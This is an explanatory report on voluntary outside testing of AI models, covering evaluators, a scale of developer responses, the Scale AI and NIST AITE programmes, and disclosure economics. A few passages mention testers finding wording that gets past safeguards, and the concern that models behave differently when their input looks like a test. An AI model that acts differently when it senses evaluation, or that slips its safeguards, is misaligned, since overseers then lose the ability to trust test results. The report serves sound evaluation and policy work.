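# Voluntary third-party testing of AI models: how open services work and whether they change what developers do

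## What voluntary outside testing is, and what would count as a change in behaviour

In voluntary outside testing, the developer of an AI model lets an independent body test it without being legally required to. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out computer tasks on their own. Testers check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, how easily users can get around its protections, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. The results go to the developer and sometimes also to a government or the public.

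Most testing still happens inside the companies. A company's own staff test its model in internal evaluations, and the company describes some of these in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations through 75 public system cards, and 68% of the evaluations were internal. Outside tests add to this internal testing, but it is harder to establish whether they change what companies do than whether they take place.

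### Who takes part

A developer is a company or group that trains or substantially modifies a model. It may have thousands of staff or be six people who have retrained somebody else's model. In a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether to submit the model and what to do about the result.

An outside evaluator tests models it did not develop. Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others are companies or non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows that it has tested some models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers.

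Governments and customers take part mainly by reading the results. A government wants early warning of what new models can do. A business that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model is safe to build on, but usually cannot check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a shared independent assessment would spare each of these buyers from doing its own. The parties' interests sometimes conflict. A developer may want a private list of faults to fix before launch, while a hospital choosing between two models would want scores it can see and compare.

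Developers tend to describe outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says it can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence of method, and supply expertise that the developer lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* goes further, calling independent tests a critical part of giving companies an incentive to improve safety. This is a claim about companies' behaviour, and it needs different evidence from a claim about the quality of the tests.

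### What a test measures

Some tests measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do when testers try hard to elicit its best performance. The AI Security Institute has concentrated on chemistry and biology, offensive hacking, and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without supervision. Its staff write and review their tests before they receive the model, because they have little time once it arrives. They start with automated question sets and tasks, which take a few days to run. In one common task, the model is scored on whether it can retrieve a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. If the scores look worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of probing by specialists and perhaps a trial with human subjects, to see whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search alone.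 The institute described this sequence as a work in progress and an ideal it had not yet reached.

A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Refusals can have the same effect, so evaluators often ask for a version of the model without them. Large developers frequently supply one under their agreements with the US government, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

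Other tests check a model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Safeguards include training the model to refuse and adding separate filters that block requests or answers. The evaluator tries, as an attacker would, to find wording that gets past them. Safeguards can be strong or weak regardless of how capable the model is, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

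Third, testers can examine a model's tendency to act against instructions or its developer's intentions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the examples of a model that lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. Tendencies are hard to test because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. NPR reported a statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who believes developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models do not expect to be watched.

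The developer's sensible options also depend on what the tester finds. A hole in a filter has an obvious fix, which engineers can often make in days. A bad tendency may require new training. A dangerous capability is often useful to honest customers too, so the developer may keep it and add safeguards or limit who can use it.

### Tests, audits and two routes to an evaluator

People in the field use "test", "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as checking whether a specific claim is true. They use assessment to cover either activity. They define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets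 a standard.

A tester with access to a model can find out whether its filter blocks a certain request, but would need access to the company to find out whether the filter runs on every product, who may switch it off, and what staff do with a model that the company uses internally and never sells. Voluntary tests of models are much narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues want, in which auditors would see training processes and governance records and interview staff. A good test result also doesn't certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for an outside evaluator to give that assurance with confidence.

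A developer can reach an outside evaluator in two main ways. The first is negotiated access, which is testing under an agreement between one developer and one evaluator, so far mostly with the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees and which give the developer considerable room to influence timing, scope and publication. A recent variant places evaluators inside the company, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot looked more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

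An open service is a testing programme to which developers of any size may apply. The US standards agency opened one in July 2026 and describes participation as "open to all" who can abide by its agreement and rules (NIST, 2026). Common tasks and metrics let each participant compare its model's performance with the others'. Developers can apply to an open service without being important enough to get a private agreement, but the service does not by itself give the evaluator deeper access or give the developer a reason to act on the results.

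Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments work this way, using public products and public information. A developer can respond to those tests too, but it has already released the model, so it can no longer take the most drastic step of withholding it.

### How the practice began

Outside testing of this kind started with non-profits. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI models. The group she founded began under the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and became the independent METR in December 2023. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with it.

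Governments joined late in 2023. The UK institute dates its work from that November, and President Biden's executive order on AI that year led to the US AI Safety Institute, which sits within the standards agency. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety.

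The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement does not mention any duty to adopt them. In November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

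This left most developers out. In February 2025 FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* observed that the US institute's voluntary testing had so far involved only large-scale companies. The AI Security Institute had explained a similar choice in its own work. It concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best in existence because it expected to learn most from them about where AI was heading, but it conceded that this could miss other systems that pose risks. A small developer may modify a strong model in ways that weaken its safeguards, and may employ nobody who knows how to check. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presented the company's new offer, open to builders of all sizes, as a remedy, and warned that governments alone were unlikely to meet the demand for testing. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services,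 so it had a commercial interest in that forecast.

### What counts as a response

Developers say that test results matter to them. Anthropic says its safety evaluations inform three decisions: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. OpenAI writes that third-party assessments help inform its deployment decisions. But a company can read a report, do exactly what it had already planned, and still truthfully say that the report informed its decision.

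A five-step scale of visible acts is stricter. The illustrations in the table are invented.

| Response level | What the developer visibly does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that outsiders can see | The model goes on sale on the planned day, and its system card omits the test |
| 1 | Reports the result | The system card describes the test and the outcome, and the model stays as it was |
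| 2 | Repairs safeguards | Engineers extend a filter to block an attack that the evaluator found |
| 3 | Retrains the model or restricts its release | The company offers the model only to customers it has vetted |
| 4 | Delays or cancels the release | The company moves the launch back by two months |

If a developer does several of these things, the highest level counts. The levels are ordered roughly by how much they burden the developer, though a two-day delay is less of a burden than retraining. They are not ranked by benefit to the public, since a good filter may prevent more harm than a two-week delay.

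Level 1 changes what outsiders know but not the model itself. It can also be misleading, because a developer that practises selective disclosure, publishing favourable results and withholding the rest, still reaches level 1 each time it publishes. For people who use the model or are affected by it, the changes that matter start at level 2.

Level 0 needs the most care because it covers developers that ignored a serious finding, developers that fixed the fault without telling anyone, and developers whose models had no fault to fix. If an evaluator tests twenty models and finds nothing wrong with fifteen, those fifteen belong at Level 0, and only the other five tests give evidence of whether developers act on findings. Any count of responses therefore has to start from the tests that found a problem, and evaluators do not always publish how many did.

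### The attribution problem

A visible response after a test may have had some other cause. In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May an outside evaluator reports that the filter misses dangerous requests when a user spreads them over several messages. Engineers fix it by 14 May, and the developer thanks the evaluator in the system card. This is clearly level 2 on the scale. However, the developer's own team had scheduled the same sort of test for 17 May and would have found the flaw then, so the public would have received the same model on the same day without the outside test.

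The effect of a test is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the test. Nobody can observe what it would have done, and small details can change the answer. If the release date had been 15 May, and the repair had again taken four days, the outside test would have spared users six days with a faulty filter. Or suppose an evaluator finds ten flaws and the developer repairs all ten before release. An outsider would count ten repairs, but if internal staff would have caught seven of the flaws in time, the outside test accounts for only three.

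Three things would support the claim that a test caused a response. The first is that the developer learned the result before it acted. This rules out some false claims but proves little, because internal and outside testing happen in the same few weeks. Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. The developer's own staff are likely to be finding and fixing problems during that time too.

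The developer's own acknowledgement is better evidence, particularly when it names the flaw and the fix, because developers know things about their decisions that nobody else does. But they also have reasons to slant their account. A company may overstate an evaluator's influence to look open to scrutiny, or understate it to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that outsiders found what its own staff had missed.

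The hardest condition to meet is that nothing else would have been enough to cause the change. Other sufficient causes could include an internal test that found the same flaw, a press report about it, or a shortage of computing power that would have delayed the launch anyway. Applied rigidly, this condition is probably too strict, because an outside finding sometimes helps staff who already had doubts make their case. The test then contributes to the change without being its only cause. Showing this would normally require internal records, or at least a comparison of what the internal and outside testers each found in the same model.

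Brundage and colleagues illustrate the difficulty when they write that pre-deployment tests by the British and American institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. If so, the events happened in the right order, and the responses reached at least level 2. But this does not show whether the developers' own teams would have found the same issues in time. Several contributors to the paper work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which is a reason to want the underlying cases as well as the summary.

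Attribution can also miss changes that testing caused. The same paper suggests that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in stronger protections earlier. If that happens, the evaluator finds little and the case is recorded as a 0, even though the developer changed the model months earlier because it expected the test. Records of what happened after the test can't reveal this effect. Detecting it would require a comparison with developers who expected no test.

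## How a testing service open to every developer works

An open testing service can change what developers do only if they submit models to it and the results point to something they can fix. The documents for Scale AI's 2025 offer and NIST's 2026 programme show what a developer submits and what it gets back, but it is much harder to find a small developer that has used either.

### Scale AI's offer

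Scale AI proposed that its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), would design tests with the US institute, and Scale would run them. According to FedScoop, the arrangement made Scale the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf.

A developer would bring its model to Scale, which would run the joint tests and return the results. The developer could then share them with the US institute, with other members of an international network of such institutes, or with nobody. The network had ten member nations at the time, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. One round of testing could serve several governments, which would otherwise each have to arrange their own access to the model.

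Scale compared the tests to college readiness exams. A developer would learn how well its model performed and could improve it before release, and the institute would use the data to inform standards and policy. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Customers pay for all of these, so a developer with a poor coding score has a commercial reason to improve it whether or not a government institute is involved. If testing shows that a model gives too much help with dangerous chemistry, the developer may have less commercial reason to fix it, because the fix could annoy paying customers.

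Developers take less risk in applying because they can keep their results private. But this also means the service's public record could contain only good results, or none at all, however many developers used it.

Scale AI had already run something similar. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) announced rankings for coding, mathematics, instruction following and multilingual ability, and invited developers to request a run of their own model by email. The rankings used held-out data, meaning test questions that the evaluator keeps secret so that no model can have trained on them. By default, Scale listed a model only if none of its developer's models had been run on the questions before.

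That rule exists because many models run on their developer's own servers, where the developer can log every question an evaluator sends and train the next model on it. Scale made exceptions for major launches where it thought the risk of this was low, but it greyed out those entries and noted the risk. The rule protects the ranking, but it is inconvenient for a developer that wants to test a model, fix it and test it again. The developer may have seen the questions by the second test, so the new score would not count by default.

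### Twenty months to a first benchmark

In February 2025 Scale told interested companies to expect more details "in the coming weeks". The partnership published its first benchmark, a standard set of test questions, twenty months later, on 28 October 2026. By then the US institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the subject had changed from mathematics, reasoning and coding to chemistry. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

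The intended user had changed too. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), published that May, described a system in which the government names the risks it wants measured, outside evaluators build and run the tests, and officials interpret the findings. Scale presented its work with the US institute as proof that this could succeed, and mentioned similar arrangements with Korea and the United Kingdom. It did not repeat the offer to builders of all sizes. It also listed developers' control over what gets tested and disclosed as a structural problem with current testing, although their freedom to decide whether to share results had been a selling point of the service fifteen months earlier.

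Scale may still accept any developer that asks, but Fenkell describes the product it has delivered as another tool for the government to assess AI risk. When FedScoop asked about other work with the agency, he said Scale could not share details.

The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions covering areas such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. In Scale's view, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic dual-use questions, where the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who leads research at Scale, gave the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process might yield a useful or a harmful material.

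Scale wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what the novice already knows. A question set can measure this only indirectly. It shows whether a model's answers are right, but a novice may misread a correct answer or lack the skill to act on it. Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with people, like those the UK institute reserves for its most worrying results.

Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models. They typically answered about 50% of the 600 questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. If each question is marked right or wrong, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about plus or minus four percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.04). The gap of about 17 points between a typical model and the best is far larger than that, but a gap of two or three points between neighbours in the ranking may be due to chance.

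In a test of dual-use chemistry, a higher accuracy score means the model is more helpful to honest and malicious users alike, so a developer can't treat the score as a pass or a fail. The results on caution are easier to act on. According to FedScoop, the models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and models that did recognise a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Sehwag's team had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

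A developer could respond by extending its filters (level 2 on the response scale) or by retraining the model to refuse more selectively (level 3). No response to DualChem has been reported, but it is too new for that to mean much.

The 30 tested models are not evidence of 30 applicants, because Scale could have tested any that were already on sale without their developers' consent. Scale described them as frontier models, a term for the most capable systems. Twenty months after the 2025 offer, which was supposed to help small developers, none is publicly known to have submitted a model. Some may have done so privately, since the terms allowed them to keep the results to themselves.

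### NIST's programme, step by step

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) comes from a different part of the agency, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral host for tests on unpublished data and says it also aims to measure the state of the art in many fields.

To join, a developer contacts NIST and accepts the programme's Participation Agreement and evaluation plan. According to NIST's *FAQs*, a model qualifies if it meets the evaluation criteria and works with AITE's API, the interface through which the testing software sends questions and collects answers.

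NIST's agreements for other programmes suggest what obligations a developer might take on, though AITE's terms may differ. NIST requires entrants in its generative AI challenges to own the algorithms they submit or have the owner's permission, which matters to anyone who has retrained another company's model. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, written for a programme on the risks and impacts of AI, covers the handover of software, access credentials and data that the AI generates.

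Participants join as either data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, it learns how well leading models do the task. For example, a hospital with thousands of unpublished scans could find out which models read them well without releasing the scans or building a testing system. A model provider submits a model and receives its scores on every available task.

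The data track also determines what AITE can measure about safety. NIST wants to be able to use data that its owners would not want distributed publicly, which could include questions about weapons as well as medical images. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers based on how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects from them. So far, it has not chosen any tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

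Models, by contrast, go into a queue, and NIST tests them first come, first served, as capacity allows. A ten-person company that applies on Monday is ahead of a large developer that applies on Tuesday. The UK institute, which concentrates on the most capable systems, would probably never test the small company's model. But NIST's capacity is scarce, so an eligible developer may wait a long time. In its first phase AITE will take only "a very limited number" of outside tests and models, while NIST practises working with outsiders. It should take a small number in the second phase, a large number in the third, and more after that. NIST has not set dates for these phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people take part. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tasks.

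Once testing starts, the model answers questions that NIST keeps in a closed environment and calls "blind data" (NIST, 2026). A model that saw the answers in training may score well only because it memorized them, and keeping the questions secret rules this out.

The first three tasks all combine images with text. One comes from quantum physics and has 641 trials, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons, and physicists tune it using diagrams of its electrical response. The model receives a patch of such a diagram and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one dot or none. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and those an expert assigned, so lower is better.

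In each of the genetics task's 10,000 trials, the model receives an image of a small region of the genome and a description of the variants identified there. It must decide whether all the variants are correct. NIST scores the model by averaging the rate at which it accepts sets that contain a mistake and the rate at which it rejects correct sets.

In the public safety task, which has 3,000 trials, the model looks at three frames from a video and answers yes or no: do they show a public safety event? Here NIST uses a weighted cost,

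C = a × (share of real events missed) + b × (share of false alarms),

where the weights a and b express how bad each error is. An emergency service might weight a missed fire far more heavily than a false alarm.

Testing was due to begin in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed no outside developer's model. The only scores were for "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST does not name. It scored 0.27 on quantum dots, 0.56 on genome variants and 0.07 on public safety.

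In those example scores, Example Model 1 did worse on the genetics task than a program that gave the same answer every time. Such a program would always make one kind of error and never the other, so its average error rate would be 0.50. The 95% confidence interval for Example Model 1's error rate ran from 0.549 to 0.572, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Reversing all its answers would have lowered its error rate to 0.44.

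The quantum result may be equally poor. If NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities, as is usual, a program that always answered one-third for each would score 0.22 at worst, which is better than the model's 0.27. If NIST adds the three errors instead, the same program could score as high as 0.67, and the model looks much better. The public safety score can't be interpreted without knowing its weights. If a missed event counted for only 0.05 in the formula, a program that always answered no would score 0.05 and appear to beat the example model while detecting nothing.

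Specialist tests can therefore expose weaknesses that a developer of a general-purpose model would never think to look for, but the developer may not act on them. A developer that sells to genetics laboratories has a reason to retrain its model after a bad score on genome images, while other developers have very little reason to. The score also doesn't measure whether the model lies or helps with weapons. NIST warns against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

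NIST posts the results of all submitted systems. Its leaderboard lists the model's name, dataset, task, score and uncertainty, and NIST also identifies the organisation that submitted the model. It publishes a summary report at least once a year. NIST says a result is not an endorsement, but developers can still quote a good score to customers. They can't withhold a bad one, which makes AITE far less open to selective disclosure than Scale's offer, although developers that expect to do badly can still choose not to submit.

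### Other schemes and their terms

Insilico Medicine (2026), a private drug discovery company, opened a service in the same week as AITE. It tests models on drug discovery and development, partly with data from its own programmes. It made the opposite choice to AITE about publication, as customers receive a score report and can choose whether to add their result to a public leaderboard. Insilico also develops AI for drug discovery, so some of its customers will be submitting their models to a competitor.

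| Scheme | Who may apply | What it tests | What the developer must provide | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI leaderboards, 2024 | Any developer, by email | Coding, mathematics, instruction following, languages | By default, a model from a developer that has not met the questions | Scale, which publishes the rankings |
| Scale AI offer, 2025 | Builders of any size | Performance, with mathematics, reasoning and coding as likely subjects | A model, before or after release | The developer |
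| NIST AITE, 2026 | Anyone who accepts the agreement and rules | Three image tasks at first | A model that works with NIST's interface | NIST, which posts all results with names |
| Insilico Medicine service, 2026 | Organisations that develop or use AI for drug discovery | Drug discovery and development | A model behind a standard chat interface | The developer |

Neither Scale's 2025 announcement nor NIST's description of AITE mentions a fee. The main drawback of AITE for developers may be losing control over their results.

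Singapore's schemes test applications built on generative models. The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 and the sandbox that followed bring in specialist firms to test applications that organisations have built, such as a bank's customer chatbot. The test can cover the whole application, including the documents it searches and the filters around it. This may suit a small company better than a test of the model alone, because a company that builds on somebody else's model can often change the application but not the model.

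AILuminate is closer to a conventional benchmark. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes it as a family of safety and security benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons. Institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore are helping to extend it to more languages and cultures, and to inputs other than text. Because it covers safety, it addresses what a government or a worried customer wants to know more directly than AITE's first tasks do. Microsoft contributes to MLCommons and also develops its own models, so the benchmark may be used to judge some of the organisations that shape it.

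### A ten-person developer applies

A hypothetical ten-person company has retrained an openly available model to answer chemists' questions and read images from laboratory instruments. It plans to release the model in eight weeks. The founders have heard that retraining can weaken a model's refusals, and they want someone outside the company to check theirs.

The company first struggles to find a test that answers its question. DualChem is the obvious candidate, but it is a tool for government, so the company would have to write to Scale and hope that the 2025 offer still stands. It would also be showing an unreleased model to a firm in which Meta, a much larger developer, bought a 49% stake in June 2025. AITE is open to applications, but none of its tasks involves refusals. The company gives up on its original question and applies to AITE anyway, because some of its customers work in genetics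 and a NIST score might impress them.

Next, the company must check that the original model's licence allows it to give a modified version to a government agency, which takes a lawyer a day or two. It must also be willing to hand over its one valuable asset. NIST promises to protect submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is not secret but needs safeguarding. The founders then have to decide whether they can accept a public result. A poor score on genome images, published under the company's name, would hurt it more than it would a large developer with a dozen products, because this company has only one.

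One engineer needs two weeks to make the model work with NIST's interface. That is a tenth of the company's working time over those two weeks, compared with one three-thousandth for a developer with 3,000 staff. Computing costs almost nothing by comparison. The three tasks involve 13,641 trials in total. If each trial used 3,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, the tests would use about 41 million tokens and cost roughly $80 at an assumed price of $2 per million.

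The company then waits for the test result. NIST promises a place in the queue but no date, and customers expect the model in six weeks. If the result arrives in week ten, it comes too late to delay the launch.

Suppose the result does come in time, and the model has an average error rate of 0.48 on genome variants, barely better than giving the same answer every time. The company knows the model has a problem but not where it lies. NIST offers scores and comparisons, but it can't hand over the failed images without spoiling the test for everyone else. To find the fault, the engineer has to collect new images, label them and look at what the model gets wrong, which could easily take longer than the application did. If the company had started with a hundred images of its own, its score would have been less credible, but it would have known within days which images the model misread.

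## Economic theory: when a developer submits a model, publishes the result and acts on it

The ten-person company had to decide whether to submit its model, and later whether to fix the fault the test revealed. Under Scale's terms it would also have had to decide whether to show anyone the result. Economists have studied the same decisions for decades among sellers of used cars, bonds and hospital care, who usually know more about quality than their customers do. Most of this theory is older than large language models. It can show whether an incentive makes a decision more or less likely, but the examples use invented numbers and don't estimate the size of the effect.

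### Why silence can force disclosure

Suppose five developers offer models whose quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five scores but not which model has which. If nobody publishes, customers will pay only what an average model is worth, which is 50. The developers with 90 and 70 can charge more by publishing, so they do. Customers can then work out that the remaining three models average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. The developer with 10 has no reason to publish, but customers can now work out its score anyway.

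Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call the unravelling result in 1981. Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie. The buyer knows that he earns more when she buys more. Milgrom proves that if the buyer always acts in her own interest on what she hears, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to her decision. She assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out, so he does worse by concealing it.

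If AI developers were in this position, voluntary testing would need no help from the law. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions this argument depends on. Quality must have a single dimension, sellers must know it fully, and disclosure must cost nothing. Customers must also notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion. Real customers may be less suspicious than this, and laboratory experiments can test whether they are.

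Customers must also be willing to pay more for any improvement in quality. That is plausible for coding scores but doubtful for safeguards, which may annoy paying customers. If a poor safeguard score doesn't lower the price, customers have no reason to penalize a developer for not publishing it.

A good result can hurt the seller by drawing attention to a hazard. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who have all been reluctant to disclose long-term harm even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. Similarly, a developer that advertised its model as the least likely to help someone poison people would remind customers that AI models can do this.

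### What it costs to prove quality

Testing takes money and staff time, even when the evaluator charges nothing. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that customers pay the quality they expect, and that proving quality costs a developer c. A developer of quality t that publishes earns t − c. If every developer below t stays silent, customers pay the silent ones their average quality, t/2. The developer at the borderline earns the same either way:

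t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

At a cost of 0.02, the 4% of developers below 0.04 do not publish. At a cost of 0.2, 40% do not publish, and at 0.5 or more nobody does. More generally, when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold disclose. Dranove and Jin trace this result to work by Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980 and by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982.

The cost c is a share of what a perfect model would earn, so a fixed cost is a greater burden for small developers. Suppose that legal advice and two weeks of engineering cost $20,000. For a developer whose model could earn at most $100,000, c is 0.2, and for one whose model could earn at most $1 million, it is 0.02. At that cost, 40% of the small developers and 4% of the larger ones publish no result.

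Customers who understand this should consider a developer's size when it publishes no result. In this example, small developers that stay silent have an average quality of 0.2, against 0.02 for larger ones. Customers still underpay a small developer with a quality of 0.39. They pay it 0.2, and it stays silent because proving its quality would leave it with 0.19 after costs. If a service did the engineering for small applicants and cut their cost to 0.02, another 36% of small developers would disclose their quality.

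Whether that is worth public money depends on what else the test achieves. In the example, the average price across all developers is 0.5 however many of them publish. Disclosure moves money from weak developers to strong ones, and the money spent on proof is lost. Dranove and Jin report Jovanovic's finding that compulsory disclosure is socially excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. Testing therefore has to bring some other benefit, such as helping customers choose a model that suits them or leading developers to fix faults.

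### Hiding among the untested

The buyer in Milgrom's model can check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", but customers of AI developers usually can't check such a claim. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data nobody could verify. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that disclosure remains partial when some sellers have no information to disclose.

Suppose that half of all developers have no test result for an innocent reason, such as a full queue at the testing service. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing a result now costs nothing. Untested developers have an average quality of 0.5. Tested developers with results below some level t join them in silence, and customers can't tell the two groups apart. The price of a silent developer's model is then the average of the mixed group:

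(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t).

A tested developer stays silent if this price exceeds its model's quality. The two are equal at the cutoff quality t, which gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is about 0.41. Of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no result and about 21 because their result is below 0.41. Customers pay 0.41 for each of these 71 models, although the 21 with low results have an average quality of only 0.21.

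Developers can hide poor results more easily when testing is less common. If a share u of developers has no result, the same calculation gives a threshold of √u/(1 + √u), below which developers withhold their results.

| Share of developers with no result | Tested developers hide results below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

Applicants can therefore hide a bad result most easily in a new service's early years, when hardly anyone has used it. Scale's offer also lets a developer keep its application secret. If Scale published applicants' names without their scores, customers could ask a tested developer for its result and infer a bad score from a refusal. That would restore much of the pressure to disclose in Milgrom's argument, but it might also deter developers who fear a bad score from applying.

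Requiring developers to publish their test results can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. The reason is easiest to see when testing costs almost nothing and, unlike in Dye's setting, any developer can do it. Without a disclosure rule, a silent developer can't convince customers that it never ran a test, because it could have tested privately and withheld the result. Customers assume the worst, so the developer might as well test and publish.

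If a law makes developers publish every result they have, customers know that a developer with no published result has not tested, and they pay it for average quality, 0.5. A developer that tests also earns 0.5 on average, less the cost of the test. It therefore gains nothing by testing, and if it dislikes risk it has a reason not to. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

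This problem partly affects NIST's programme, because its publication rule doesn't cover tests that developers run themselves. A developer can first test its model on similar images and enter only if the model does well. Developers that stay out because they expect a bad score are hard to distinguish from those that have never heard of the programme.

The case against compulsory publication is weaker if developers use tests to improve their models. Suppose a test costs 0.02 and has a 30% chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault costs 0.05 and raises quality by 0.2. The test is worth 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.045 to the developer on average, which is more than it costs. Testing is therefore worthwhile even under a publication rule, provided the developer can fix the fault and have the model retested before customers see a score.

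Privacy can benefit the overseer too. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, studied an agent who tests a product and a decision maker who has a higher safety standard and may withdraw it. She compared open testing with hidden testing, where the agent chooses whether to disclose the findings. The agent benefits from hidden testing only if the decision maker is already inclined enough to keep the product. In that case, hidden testing leaves at least one of them better off and neither worse off if their disagreement is large, but helps the agent at the decision maker's expense if it is small. A government may therefore be right to let developers keep results private, but it needs to know how far its safety standard is from theirs.

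### How much an evaluator reveals

So far the evaluator has measured quality and reported it, but an evaluator that wants to make money may prefer to report less. A monopoly could sell a certificate marked only "certified", without running any test. If customers believe that only the worst developer would go without one, every other developer needs the certificate to earn 0.5 instead of nothing. The monopoly can then charge almost 0.5 and take nearly all the money developers earn, while customers learn almost nothing about quality.

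Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

Lizzeri's sellers know the quality of what they sell, but AI developers often don't. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers who are only partly informed, which better describes a company that has run some internal tests. A certifier can then reveal soft information, which is what the seller already believes, and hard information, which is new data from a test. The paper's main result is that a monopoly certifier reveals all the soft information but not all the hard information.

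In the worked example, a product is either high or low quality, and sellers differ in how likely they think high quality is. A monopoly certifier sells certificates that contain no test data, at many prices. A seller who is 80% confident pays 0.64, the customer infers that confidence from the price, and the seller earns back exactly what it paid. Trade creates an average value of 0.25 with no information, about 0.33 once sellers' beliefs are public, and 0.50 with full knowledge of quality. Because the certifier reveals only sellers' beliefs, the market misses two-thirds of the possible gain.

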